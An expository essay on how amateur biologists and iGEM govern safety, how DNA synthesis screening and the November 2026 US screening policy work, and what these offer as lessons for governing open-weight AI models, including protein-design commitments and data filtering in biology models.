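In 2011 DIYbio.org and the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, organised two congresses to write a code of ethics. According to DIYbio.org's *Codes*, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May, and members of six American groups, including Genspace from Brooklyn and BioCurious from Silicon Valley, met in San Francisco in July. The organisers had intended to write a single global code (Erikainen, 2022, *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*), but each congress wrote its own.

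The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven principles and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has ten, each explained in a sentence. They share five: open access to biotechnology, transparency, public education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North American draft also calls for respect for the environment and praises tinkering as a source of insight and innovation. The European draft also includes modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), listening to other people's concerns, respect for humans and all living systems, responsibility towards those systems, and accountability.

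Some of the shared principles also differ in wording. Under the American draft, people "should" use biotechnology only for peaceful purposes, while under the European draft they "must". The Americans wanted to engage the public about the possibilities of biotechnology, and the Europeans wanted to explain its benefits and implications. Overall, the European draft is more about duties to other people.

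Both drafts cover safety in the same three words, "Adopt safe practices." This gives a beginner no guidance on whether to grow bacteria in the kitchen. The European draft calls for people to remain accountable for upholding the code but doesn't specify to whom. Neither draft includes a penalty or a way to complain, and the American one invites readers to adapt it and write their own. This probably suited a movement with no membership list and many members who disliked authority.

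DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page now presents the drafts as founding documents and notes that neither has been formally revised since 2011. Kuiken wrote that nobody had meant the codes to stay fixed, or expected every amateur to adopt them. Many groups' websites still link to them.

Newer guidance came from other parts of the movement. In 2019 the Global Community Bio Summit, a regular meeting first held in 2017, adopted an ethics document with 12 principles phrased as questions, such as how members would hold each other accountable. In 2020 a group of community biosafety leaders launched a 260-page safety handbook that anyone could read online. It recommends that each lab appoint at least one person to screen projects, with a committee to help, and advises labs not to treat desperate patients who approach them for cheap or experimental cures. It gives no specific advice on CRISPR because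 its editors thought the safety requirements for new editing methods were still unclear.

### Labs, experts and the FBI

Community labs do much of the practical work of keeping amateurs safe, and they can turn away a person or a project. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and what they plan to do. They consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project is beyond their expertise. BioCurious requires safety training even for experienced scientists, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014). The lab's safety committee can approve, change or reject a request to use an organism not on its approved list. BioCurious also bans members from injecting people and from taking genetically modified material home.

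Most community labs allow only experiments at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers work with no significant risk to people or the environment. At least one, in Berkeley, permits Level 2 work, which can involve moderate hazards. A lab can keep members from doing an experiment on its premises, but someone whose project it rejects can still order supplies and try the experiment at home.

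People who worked alone could also get help from a website that DIYbio.org launched in January 2013, where volunteers with professional biosafety qualifications answered amateurs' questions. DIYbio.org later closed the service because liability insurance cost too much, and the organization largely stopped operating in 2018. Mehlman and colleagues found almost no other source of such advice for independent experimenters.

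In 2004 and 2008 the FBI raided basement laboratories that it suspected of containing dangerous chemicals. From 2009 it sent observers to meetings and labs instead, and later organised annual conferences with safety training. The amateurs knew the FBI was watching when they wrote their own codes. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30 per cent of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70 per cent were law enforcement. Kuiken thinks both sides gained from the contact. Lab members know whom to call if they notice something suspicious, and agents have learned to tell a community lab from a methamphetamine lab.

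During the COVID-19 pandemic, amateurs tried to apply safety rules across many countries. The online platform Just One Giant Lab became a hub for their research on the virus in 2020. Its members quickly set up a biosafety board and wrote guidelines. The board only gave advice. Some of its members thought the community would reject compulsory review, and some worried about being liable for projects they had approved. Months later, a group that had published instructions for making and self-administering a COVID-19 vaccine showed interest in joining, but the platform's leaders did not accept it. The board was no longer active by then, and those involved disagree about how much the guidelines influenced the decision.

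### The dispute over Josiah Zayner's kits

In November 2015 Josiah Zayner, an American biologist, began raising money online to produce CRISPR kits for home use. He collected almost $34,000 in 30 days and eventually more than $62,000, six times his goal. In March 2016 Kuiken wrote in a *Nature* comment that the campaign "does not seem to comply" with the DIYbio.org code. *Scientific American* reprinted the comment as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*

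Kuiken objected to the campaign video, which showed Petri dishes of samples stored next to food. He was not worried about the power of the kits, since amateurs were already using other tools to alter the same kinds of bacteria and yeast. Professional laboratories forbid storing samples next to food, so he had a reasonable case that Zayner was setting a bad example. But he had to take that standard from professional laboratories, because the code does not define safe practices.

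Koeng shared Kuiken's comment with the DIYbio mailing list (*Governance*, 2016), where a member called Pieter defended Zayner. Pieter thought Zayner's company, The ODIN, embodied DIYbio much better than a code from 2011 did. Kuiken had written that rules work only if people develop and agree on them together, and Pieter replied that after five years "together" no longer included everybody. He was also suspicious of Kuiken's suggestion that crowdfunding platforms and funding agencies should have their own norms, and asked whether it was an attempt to control the money.

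This was one reply on a mailing list, so it can't show what most amateurs thought, but it does point to a weakness in the code. Kuiken, who had helped run the congresses, naturally saw their drafts as the movement's standard, but someone who joined in 2015 had not taken part and had signed nothing. The movement also had no body that could decide whether Zayner had broken the code or whether it applied to him at all.

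Zayner's critics had little success with the code. He kept selling kits and became more provocative. In 2017 he broadcast himself injecting DNA that he hoped would make his muscles grow, but they did not. That year the FDA announced that selling unapproved gene therapy kits for self-administration was illegal. In 2019 California passed a law requiring sellers to label such kits as not for self-administration, but according to MIT Technology Review, no product then on sale met the law's definition. By 2023 the FDA had taken no enforcement action against any individual amateur.

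### Evidence on amateurs' safety

Mehlman and colleagues knew of no dangerous lapses in community labs, and judged in 2023 that self-regulation was working well enough. Some self-experiments troubled them, though none seemed to have caused serious harm. Kuiken similarly acknowledged stunts and missteps, but pointed out that amateurs had caused no pandemics or environmental disasters. He had already described amateurs as good at policing themselves in an earlier article, *DIYbio*.

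The absence of reported accidents is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than regular inspections would provide. Some amateurs are secretive, and an accident at home may go unreported. Mehlman and colleagues want the community to expect members to report questionable experiments, which would make the record more informative.

The difficulty of biology has also protected people. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris found that amateurs struggled with even basic experiments, and that those who did more advanced work tended to be trained biologists. Working with dangerous pathogens takes more skill and equipment than most amateurs working at home have. Nobody can say how much of the good record is due to care rather than this difficulty. If better tools make the work easier, safety will depend more on amateurs' care.

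Mehlman and colleagues propose a volunteer review board to which amateurs could submit their plans in confidence. To give amateurs a selfish reason to ask for a safety review, the board could arrange liability insurance for those who used it, as amateur rocketry and model aircraft associations do for their members. Amateurs who followed the board's advice could also cite this in court if an experiment went wrong. Somebody would still have to pay for the board's own insurance, the cost that ended the earlier advice service.

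The movement was still active in 2025. *Make your own laboratory* (2025) describes people working in garages, kitchens and community spaces. Members interviewed in Canada, Britain and Germany for *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025) still talk about open science and compare their work with open-source software, so the ideals in the 2011 drafts have evidently lasted better than the organisation that published them.

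### How iGEM checks a project

iGEM, short for International Genetically Engineered Machine, began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It became a summer competition with five teams in 2004. By 2018 it had 340 teams from 42 countries and more than 5,000 participants. *iGEM 2021* reports 350 projects and 7,314 participants, and a *Meeting report* (2025) covers 400 projects. Most participants are university or school students, though some community labs also enter. Each team spends most of a year engineering an organism or other biological system from standard pieces of DNA, then presents the results at a gathering called the Jamboree.

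iGEM teams come from countries with very different laws. David Gillum, who has served on iGEM's Safety and Security Committee, says no international rules exist for this kind of engineering, so iGEM has to write its own to keep people safe and treat teams fairly. The committee is made up of volunteer experts from universities, industry and government, and it makes the final decisions on safety. Teams must also obey their own country's laws and their institution's rules.

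In the competitions from 2018 to 2021, the checks worked roughly like this:

1. While planning, a team identifies the risks of its project and compares its materials with iGEM's White List of organisms and parts that are safe to use in an ordinary laboratory.
2. Before most laboratory work begins, it submits a draft Safety and Security form describing the project, the risks and the precautions. An instructor has to sign it, and the team must update it if the plans change.
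3. To use anything outside the White List, the team files a Check-In form and waits for the committee's permission. Experiments on vertebrates, or on animals such as octopuses, need a separate form explaining why the team cannot avoid using animals and how it will limit their number and suffering.
4. Certified biosafety professionals, working through a commercial partner, read every team's forms and refer possible problems to the committee. Another company screens the DNA parts in iGEM's public registry, and iGEM puts a "Red Flag" on any that might be hazardous in some combinations.
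5. When laboratory work is ending, the team submits a final form. Reviewers and judges also read the website on which it documents its experiments, and other participants can question it at the Jamboree.

iGEM teams cannot get permission to work with organisms in the two highest risk groups or to use parts from organisms in the highest group. They also cannot get permission to release an engineered organism outside the laboratory or put one into a person during the competition.

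A request from 2018 shows how the permission step can work. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article written from inside the programme, describes a European team that wanted to use DNA from the bacterium that causes typhoid. This DNA helps the bacterium infect cells, but the team wanted to use it to help harmless laboratory bacteria release proteins. The team's Check-In form named a different type of Salmonella, and after some questions the team confirmed that this was the one it needed. The committee examined the precautions and asked Canadian officials whether a supplier in Canada would need an export licence. The committee and the team's university approved the work, and the team avoided the export question by finding a supplier within the European Union.

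### Awards and penalties

iGEM rewards teams for thinking about the consequences of their work. Under the rules Kuiken describes, a team could not win a silver medal without investigating a social or ethical question raised by its project. To use this work towards a gold medal, it had to show that what it learned had changed the project. iGEM also gives a special award for safety and security.

The committee can immediately disqualify a team that breaks the rules, and can readmit the team if it changes its project to comply. iGEM says that teams that fail to provide safety information are also quickly disqualified. In serious cases, it can report a team to its university. Students who have worked on a project for months have a lot to lose, so the threat is probably effective even if iGEM seldom carries it out. Neither Kuiken nor the programme's staff report how often iGEM has done so.

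The system still depends heavily on what teams disclose. iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2021) says, "If you don't tell us, we don't know." Project websites and informal workshops give reviewers other chances to notice a problem, but a team could leave an experiment out of those too.

Students sometimes spot a risk that the reviewers would probably miss. In 2018 a team from Bielefeld University in Germany planned to engineer bacteria to extract copper from electronic waste. The team realised that someone could use a similar organism to damage working electronics, so it switched to recovering metals from mine water. Biosecurity rules mostly concern diseases, so this risk would have been easy to overlook. Earlier teams from the same university had studied dual-use research (work that people could use for harm as well as good), which helped this one recognise the problem.

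The Bielefeld students then surveyed other participants and received 249 responses from members of 63 teams. Of the respondents, 61 per cent did not know what "dual use" meant and 60 per cent did not know whom to ask about concerns. The respondents may not have been typical, and a student can notice a danger without knowing the technical term. Even so, the result suggests that many participants filled in the forms without understanding much of the reasoning behind them.

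### The gene-drive near miss

Normally, an animal passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a genetic change can spread through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a mistake could cross borders and last for generations.

iGEM's safety experts discussed gene drives at their annual meeting in September 2015 and thought they had several years to write a policy. Later that year, scientists published a demonstration in yeast. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, recount that it took only 11 months for an iGEM team to attempt something similar.

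The team, from the University of Minnesota, wanted to build a gene drive that would remove a gene from yeast and turn the cells red, along with a "recovery drive" that would put the gene back when they added an antibiotic. They hoped such a pair could one day make mosquito control safer. They got some components to work but never had a functioning drive. Gene-drive researchers told the press that the project was not dangerous.

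iGEM nevertheless considers it a near miss, because several checks failed together. The students had filled in the general safety form, and a certified professional had reviewed it without raising any concern. Their university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives and did not know about the work. iGEM's own rules concentrated on dangers such as pathogens, toxins and invasive species, and the project used none of these. The organisers found out what the students were doing only when they arrived at the Jamboree to present it.

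The team had broken no rule. The committee spent considerable time discussing the project with the students, who had thought about the ethics but were surprised by the attention. Committee members drafted a policy at the same event, and iGEM published it in February 2017 after leading researchers reviewed it. Kuiken calls it the world's first policy on gene drives.

Under this policy, a team may not work on a gene drive unless the committee makes an exception. The team has to:

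- show that the project is safe and that nothing will leave the laboratory;
- follow published precautions for gene-drive experiments;
- discuss its plans on a call with experts, including an experienced gene-drive researcher and a current or former regulator;
- buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders;
- keep any complete, working drive out of iGEM's registry of parts.

A team that conceals such work can be disqualified.

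Defining a gene drive proved difficult. Millett and colleagues describe the 2017 definition as based on function, but much of it was about inserting Cas9, the enzyme that cuts DNA in CRISPR, or a similar enzyme into the genome of a sexually reproducing species. Three teams in 2017 and three more in 2018 declared gene-drive projects, but the committee found that none was building a gene drive. Some had inserted an enzyme at random places in the genome, which does not create a drive. Others were working with body cells, which do not pass changes on to offspring.

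The revised 2019 policy begins by stating the purpose of a gene drive, which is to make a genetic marker appear more often in an organism's offspring. It excludes both kinds of harmless work. While writing their case study, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers might think the policy's list of enzymes was complete, so they changed the wording again.

No team had declared a gene-drive project under the new definition by the time the case study appeared in 2022, and iGEM knew of no such research in the competition since Minnesota's. Millett and colleagues suggest that the extra work and the clear signal of disapproval may have put teams off. That is plausible, though some teams may have preferred other subjects. The six mistaken declarations are more informative because they show that at least some students read the policy and were willing to report themselves, but they don't show whether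 anyone failed to report a real gene drive.

### Lessons from the case

Millett and colleagues wrote mainly for American policymakers, who were considering national rules on gene drives. Their most practical advice was to prepare before a formal regulation exists. iGEM noticed the technology a year before it needed a rule but still had none when the time came. However, its earlier discussions had introduced it to the right experts, so the committee could adopt a policy within days of drafting it.

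They also concluded that safety checks should not rely on lists of dangerous pathogens, since a harmless species can carry a gene drive. Regulators need to consider what a project could do as well as what it contains. Definitions and rules need regular revision as people discover how others misread them.

Expert review was useful but not enough on its own. iGEM could consult some of the scientists who had built the first gene drives, but a national regulator with many more projects would soon run out of such people. A single expert can also be wrong. Millett and colleagues therefore recommended using several methods to find risky work, and asked other organisations to publish their near misses so that everyone could learn from them.

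Most evaluations of iGEM's programme come from people who ran or advised it. Piers Millett was iGEM's vice president for safety and security, and Tessa Alexanian was a safety and security officer. They also wrote a broader assessment, *Implementing adaptive risk management for synthetic biology* (Millett and Alexanian, 2021). Kuiken had been involved with iGEM and DIYbio for nearly a decade when he published his chapter.

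These insiders were frank about the Minnesota case, and outsiders could hardly have reconstructed it without them. Their general claim that the programme works is harder to accept on their word, because they had no comparison group of similar students working without iGEM's rules, and the published accounts don't show what proportion of risky projects the reviewers catch. An independent group could estimate that proportion by submitting fictitious projects with hidden problems.

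iGEM reviews its forms, White List and policies before each season, so details may have changed since 2021. The organisation has moved its Jamboree to Paris and continues to grow.

### Kuiken's case for collective governance

Kuiken argues that students and amateurs have shown a way to manage biotechnology when traditional institutions no longer control who uses it. He calls it collective governance, in which participants, experts and officials make and apply rules together. He thinks that with proper funding it could deal with the safety, security and ethical problems of this new biology.

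In his view it depends on flexibility and on support from the people who have to follow the rules. iGEM's participants accept its programme because it combines the requirements of many countries into one standard for every team and offers prizes as well as penalties. Amateur biologists support their codes because they know that one person's mistake could damage everyone's reputation. iGEM can also change its rules every year, or even during a competition, while most government agencies would need new legal powers to move so quickly.

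The argument is stronger for iGEM than for DIYbio, because a team that wants a medal has to accept iGEM's conditions, while an amateur can ignore the codes and lose very little. Concern for the movement's reputation may restrain people who value their place in it, but it did not restrain Zayner, who attracted customers and attention partly by being controversial. Funding has also been a weakness, as the closure of the expert advice service showed. Kuiken conceded that extending these systems to other technologies might require new legal authorities, so he was not claiming that voluntary rules could always replace the law.

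A more basic objection is that computer hackers had their own ethics, yet other people still wrote huge amounts of malicious software. Jefferson (2013), in *The role of codes of conduct in the amateur biology community*, reports that some commentators expected the same in biology. She replied that severe restrictions could drive an open community underground, and that officials should keep talking to amateurs instead. She also thought amateurs were more willing to discuss these issues than many professional scientists.

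Jefferson's reply is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that a code can stop someone who wants to cause harm. The codes and training are better suited to well-meaning people, who may not have noticed a danger and will usually change their plans once they do, as the Bielefeld students did. An open community may also notice and report a malicious person, which is one reason the FBI built contacts there. Beyond that, the public has to rely on criminal law and on the difficulty of making a biological weapon.

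## How the biology rules compare with those of open AI

An amateur biologist who wants to cause harm first has to get DNA, enzymes and equipment, usually from a company. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model needs only a file that anyone can copy. The table compares the biology and AI communities on this and five other points.

| | DIYbio | iGEM | EleutherAI | BigScience | Fine-tuning community |
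|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a member | Anyone who claims to be; labs choose their own members | Registered teams | Anyone on the chat server, plus staff since 2023 | People who registered for the project | No membership |
| What a member loses by breaking a rule | Reputation, perhaps a place in a lab | Medals, or the place in the competition | Reputation, perhaps a share of the computing power | Standing in the project | Reputation, perhaps an account on a host |
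| Who checks | Lab directors and safety committees; nobody at home | Hired professionals and an expert committee | The core team and other members | Working groups, until release | Other users, mostly for false claims |
| Whether a supplier can refuse materials | Yes, sellers of DNA and reagents | Yes, sellers of DNA and reagents | Only computing power for training | Only computing power and some data | Hardly, once a base model is public |
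| Whether a mistake can be undone | Usually, if it stays in the lab | Usually, if it stays in the lab | Not after release | Not after release | Not after release |
| What law stands behind the norm | Laws on pathogens, gene editing and medicines, with gaps | The same laws, plus university rules | Mostly copyright and contract | A licence and some data agreements | Hosts' terms and laws against particular misuses |

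### What each community can withhold

iGEM knows whom its rules cover, because every team registers. BigScience had a list of participants too, but it also hoped to influence strangers who downloaded BLOOM. People who joined DIYbio's mailing list or EleutherAI's server never had to promise anything, and those who fine-tune models at home may not think of themselves as part of a community at all.

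iGEM also has something its members want, a place in the competition. A community lab can similarly refuse someone bench space, and EleutherAI can refuse a project computing power. These refusals matter to people who still need the group's help. A person who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developers, who have nothing left to withhold.

The same difference affects when checks are useful. iGEM's committee can still stop a project months after it begins, while EleutherAI and BigScience could contain a fault only before release. Fine-tuners mostly check models after publication, when a check can still embarrass a developer over false test scores but can't contain a dangerous model.

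A laboratory can usually destroy bacteria it should not have made, but it loses this advantage over open AI developers if the bacteria escape. An escaped organism may then be worse than a released model, because it can multiply without anyone's help, while a model does nothing until someone runs it. iGEM therefore forbids teams to release engineered organisms, whereas open-weight models are made to be published.

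Biology's norms also rest on older laws. In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates which sites may obtain, store and work with certain pathogens and toxins, as the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* explains. The member states of the Australia Group coordinate export controls on listed pathogens and some of their genes. An amateur who has never heard of the DIYbio codes still has to obey such laws. Publishing an uncensored model is probably legal in most countries, although people who use it may break the law.

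As written, the DIYbio codes look most like BigScience's ethical charter, which also had no penalties. The important difference in practice is that an amateur who ignores the codes still has to order from a supplier.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Screening means checking these orders before shipping them. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* describes how members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a close match, a person reviews the order. The company also checks the customer and tries to sell only to genuine users at recognised institutions or businesses.

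The customer check could affect amateurs more than any code of ethics does. Harmless hobbyists with no affiliation may have trouble passing it, which gives them a reason to join a community lab, where other people can see what they are doing.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American policy institute IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene against engineered pandemics. Its authors and their research partners considered more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA. A DNA order also shows who is buying and what they want, whereas a pipette order shows almost nothing about its purpose.

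Screening began as a norm. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, and three years later five suppliers founded the consortium. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that the consortium had grown to 23 members. A company must show it can screen before joining, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards. By about 2019 its members made roughly 80 per cent of the synthetic DNA that researchers used.

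That is a much better record than any AI licence has, but according to IFP, too few of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA screen well, even after two decades of voluntary measures. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts argued over its methods, but several unpublished studies supported the general finding.

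The companies are reluctant because screening protects the public, while the supplier pays for it and may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, which free software can do. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, so cost may soon be a weaker excuse.

Even a conscientious supplier can miss hazardous sequences. Students from the University of Lethbridge in Canada, competing in iGEM, twice tested whether such sequences could get past the checks in disguise. In 2013 two companies recognised them. In 2017 the students tried a different disguise, and none of the five participating companies recognised it. The team shared its results with the consortium and helped it improve its procedures. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that four updated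 tools were effective against sequences altered by AI, two of them only after further upgrades. He warned that new approaches were urgently needed.

### The American screening policy of November 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. It later made screening a condition of research funding, but a 2025 executive order overturned that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The replacement for that requirement came on 5 November 2026.

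Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen all but very short sequences with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and that the breach can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

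The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory and so bypass the suppliers. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Machines already in use are a gap, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

The sanction works much like iGEM's, by threatening to take away something researchers want, in this case federal money. University biologists therefore have to comply, but amateurs who pay for their own experiments and privately funded companies do not. The new rule has the least effect on the people with the fewest professional checks on their work. Suppliers may decide to screen every order because running two systems is awkward, but they are not required to.

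Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its terms vague, and he hoped it would lead companies to screen all customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence.

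Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market, but neither had become law by mid-November. In June, scientists, technologists and former officials signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). They included David Baker, a Nobel-winning protein designer, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand were considering requirements of their own. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects screening to spread abroad without a treaty because suppliers will want access to the American market. This has already happened on a small scale: a German supplier told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

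### Whether partial screening can work

DNA screening appears to have the same weakest-link problem as dangerous open models, but IFP disputes this. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. Similarly, if would-be attackers do not know which suppliers screen orders, they risk an investigation every time they order.

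IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled this choice. In their model, screening did little good when only a few suppliers took part, but its benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 per cent. IFP therefore aims to cover more than 80 per cent of companies. The model can't be checked against real attacks, because there are no known attacks with synthetic DNA.

The argument also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP advises against publishing lists of them. This advice is hard to reconcile with the American policy, since researchers who may buy only from certified suppliers have to know which ones are certified. A law requiring every supplier to screen would avoid the conflict.

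Partial screening is plausible in biology because a supplier has to manufacture each order, and the next buyer has to place another. Open-weight models are different because a single website with lax screening can give the same model to everybody, and each downloader can pass it on. Someone looking for a model also risks little by trying several sites, since failed downloads usually aren't reported to the police.

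### Control points in AI

AI has businesses in comparable positions. Hosts distribute models, cloud companies and chip makers supply computing power, and a few developers make the base models that others adapt. People who think norms can be backed up in AI as they are in biology can point to all three.

Model hosts are the most obvious equivalent of DNA suppliers. They can make a model harder to find, though users re-uploaded thousands of the models that Civitai deleted. A host could follow the DNA system more closely by checking who downloads the riskiest models and keeping records. That would be a useful barrier for new models, as long as no copy was available elsewhere without the check.

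Computing power limits who can train large models from scratch. EleutherAI and BigScience both depended on other organisations' hardware, and those organisations could have asked for a safety review in return. Hardware suppliers have much less influence over people who fine-tune or run a finished model at home.

Restricting computing power is a particularly poor way to regulate biology models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that data limits their progress more than computing power does. Most of the models are small, and the largest biology-specific training runs use about a hundredth as much computation as those for frontier language models, so a rule aimed at very large training runs would miss nearly all biology models.

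Developers of base models have the strongest position because they can act before anyone has a copy. If they remove dangerous material from the training data, the change affects every derivative. But people can still use older models trained without that precaution, and a rival can publish a new base model with less care. Epoch AI found that only about one in five biology models were fine-tuned from another model. The most common base was ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, with 58 derivatives among the 1,196 models surveyed. Even the strictest precautions in ESM-2 would therefore not have reached most developers in the field.

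All three control points therefore work, but they work best before a model is released. DNA suppliers, by contrast, can screen each new order, including orders for sequences designed with an open AI model.

### The protein designers' commitments

Biologists who build AI models made this connection between software and DNA suppliers in 2024. Their models design proteins for uses such as medicines and vaccines. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, which led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, published on 8 March 2024.

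UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries supported the call at its launch. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including Baker, who directs the institute, his fellow Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, and researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. A separate list of supporters included people from Hugging Face, DNA suppliers and the screening consortium, as well as Piers Millett and Tessa Alexanian, who had worked on safety at iGEM.

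The signatories made ten commitments, of which these are the most specific:

- They will buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to the industry's standard, and help to improve the screening.
- They will keep evaluating their software for risks. The document suggests doing this before release and limiting access if they cannot resolve a serious risk.
- They will report concerning research practices.
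- They will review the field's abilities and risks at regular, secure meetings.

According to the statement, a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the manufacture of DNA is a "key biosecurity checkpoint". This argument lets the designers keep most of their software open while supporting controls on DNA manufacture. EleutherAI had no equivalent argument, because a language model's output, such as a fraudulent email, can do harm without being manufactured.

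The statement has familiar weaknesses as a norm. Its commitments are voluntary, each signatory decides how to carry them out, signing does not bind the scientist's employer, and the statement includes no penalty for breaking them. It suggests that screening could become a condition for publishing research, which would give journals the kind of influence over scientists that iGEM has over students.

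The promise about DNA is still stronger than most pledges in the DIYbio codes or BigScience's charter, because it names a specific action that someone could check in purchase records. Under the new American policy, signatories with federal grants will also have to do much of what they promised or lose their funding, but no such penalty backs their promise to assess new models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary assessment will not be enough because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard method. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* records further recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders from a workshop in January 2025.

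### Evo 2 and safeguards in biology models

Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute in California, is one of the clearest cases of developers limiting what an open model could learn. They left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of its training data, and reported assessing its risks before release. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute had signed the protein designers' commitments. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, similarly filtered the data for its open-weight version.

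EleutherAI later tested the same basic approach on language models. Epoch AI cautions that someone with suitable data could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted this for a while, but the result may not carry over to a model trained on DNA.

Few developers have followed Evo 2's example. Epoch AI surveyed models released since September 2024 and found that 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguards. The share was 95 per cent among frontier language models, which can also answer questions about biology. Among the other models, it was 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models, and around a third of those had filtered training data. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5 per cent had a documented risk assessment.

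These figures do not show that the other models are dangerous. Nearly half of the models surveyed design proteins or small molecules, often for drugs, and many may need no special protection. Epoch AI gathered most of its information by having a language model read published papers, so it would have missed precautions that developers did not write about. It also did not test whether the safeguards worked. *We need more empirical research on biological AI models* makes the related point that a catalogue can list a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do.

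The survey suggests that the 2024 commitments have not made documented safety work normal in the field, though some signatories may take precautions privately. Universities produce most of these models, and their researchers depend on grants and journals, so a funder could require a risk assessment before release, much as the American government now requires screened DNA. A funder would have no such influence over a hobbyist who fine-tunes the published model at home.

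## Whether norms can replace binding agreements

A norm that only some people follow can still do a lot of good if each person who follows it adds some benefit, whatever the others do. If 60 per cent of developers document their models properly, the people who use those models are better informed. The public may even get more than 60 per cent of the possible benefit, since the most downloaded models are also the most likely to have a model card.

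Norms can fail to prevent other problems if even one developer ignores them. For example, if someone published an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, an attacker could use it even if a thousand other developers had withheld similar models.

Many harms lie between these extremes. Someone who wants to harass a colleague with fake nude pictures also needs only one tool, but many people will try such a tool only if it is easy to find, so each tool a host removes may spare someone.

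### The chance of at least one release

Suppose that *n* developers could each publish a dangerous model, and that each does so with probability *p*, whether through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake about the danger. The chance that a particular developer holds back is 1 − p. If the developers decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is:

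1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 10 developers independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.99)^10, or about 10 per cent. With 1,000 developers, the chance that none publishes is (0.99)^1000, or about 0.00004, so a release is almost certain.

| Developers | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
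| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If 10 developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a model in breach of a norm, preventing nine out of ten breaches would cut the chance of at least one release from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Among 1,000 such developers, the same success rate would still leave a 63 per cent chance. The number of developers therefore matters as much as their reliability. A norm would be more likely to prevent any release among the few companies that can train a leading open-weight model than among the thousands of people who can fine-tune one.

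### When developers influence each other

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but they read the same papers, use the same platforms and copy each other. If all 1,000 always made the same choice, they would in effect make one decision, and the chance of a release would be 1 per cent. Shared norms bring a community somewhat closer to this. A developer with doubts can ask others for advice, and a good warning can make everyone more careful at once.

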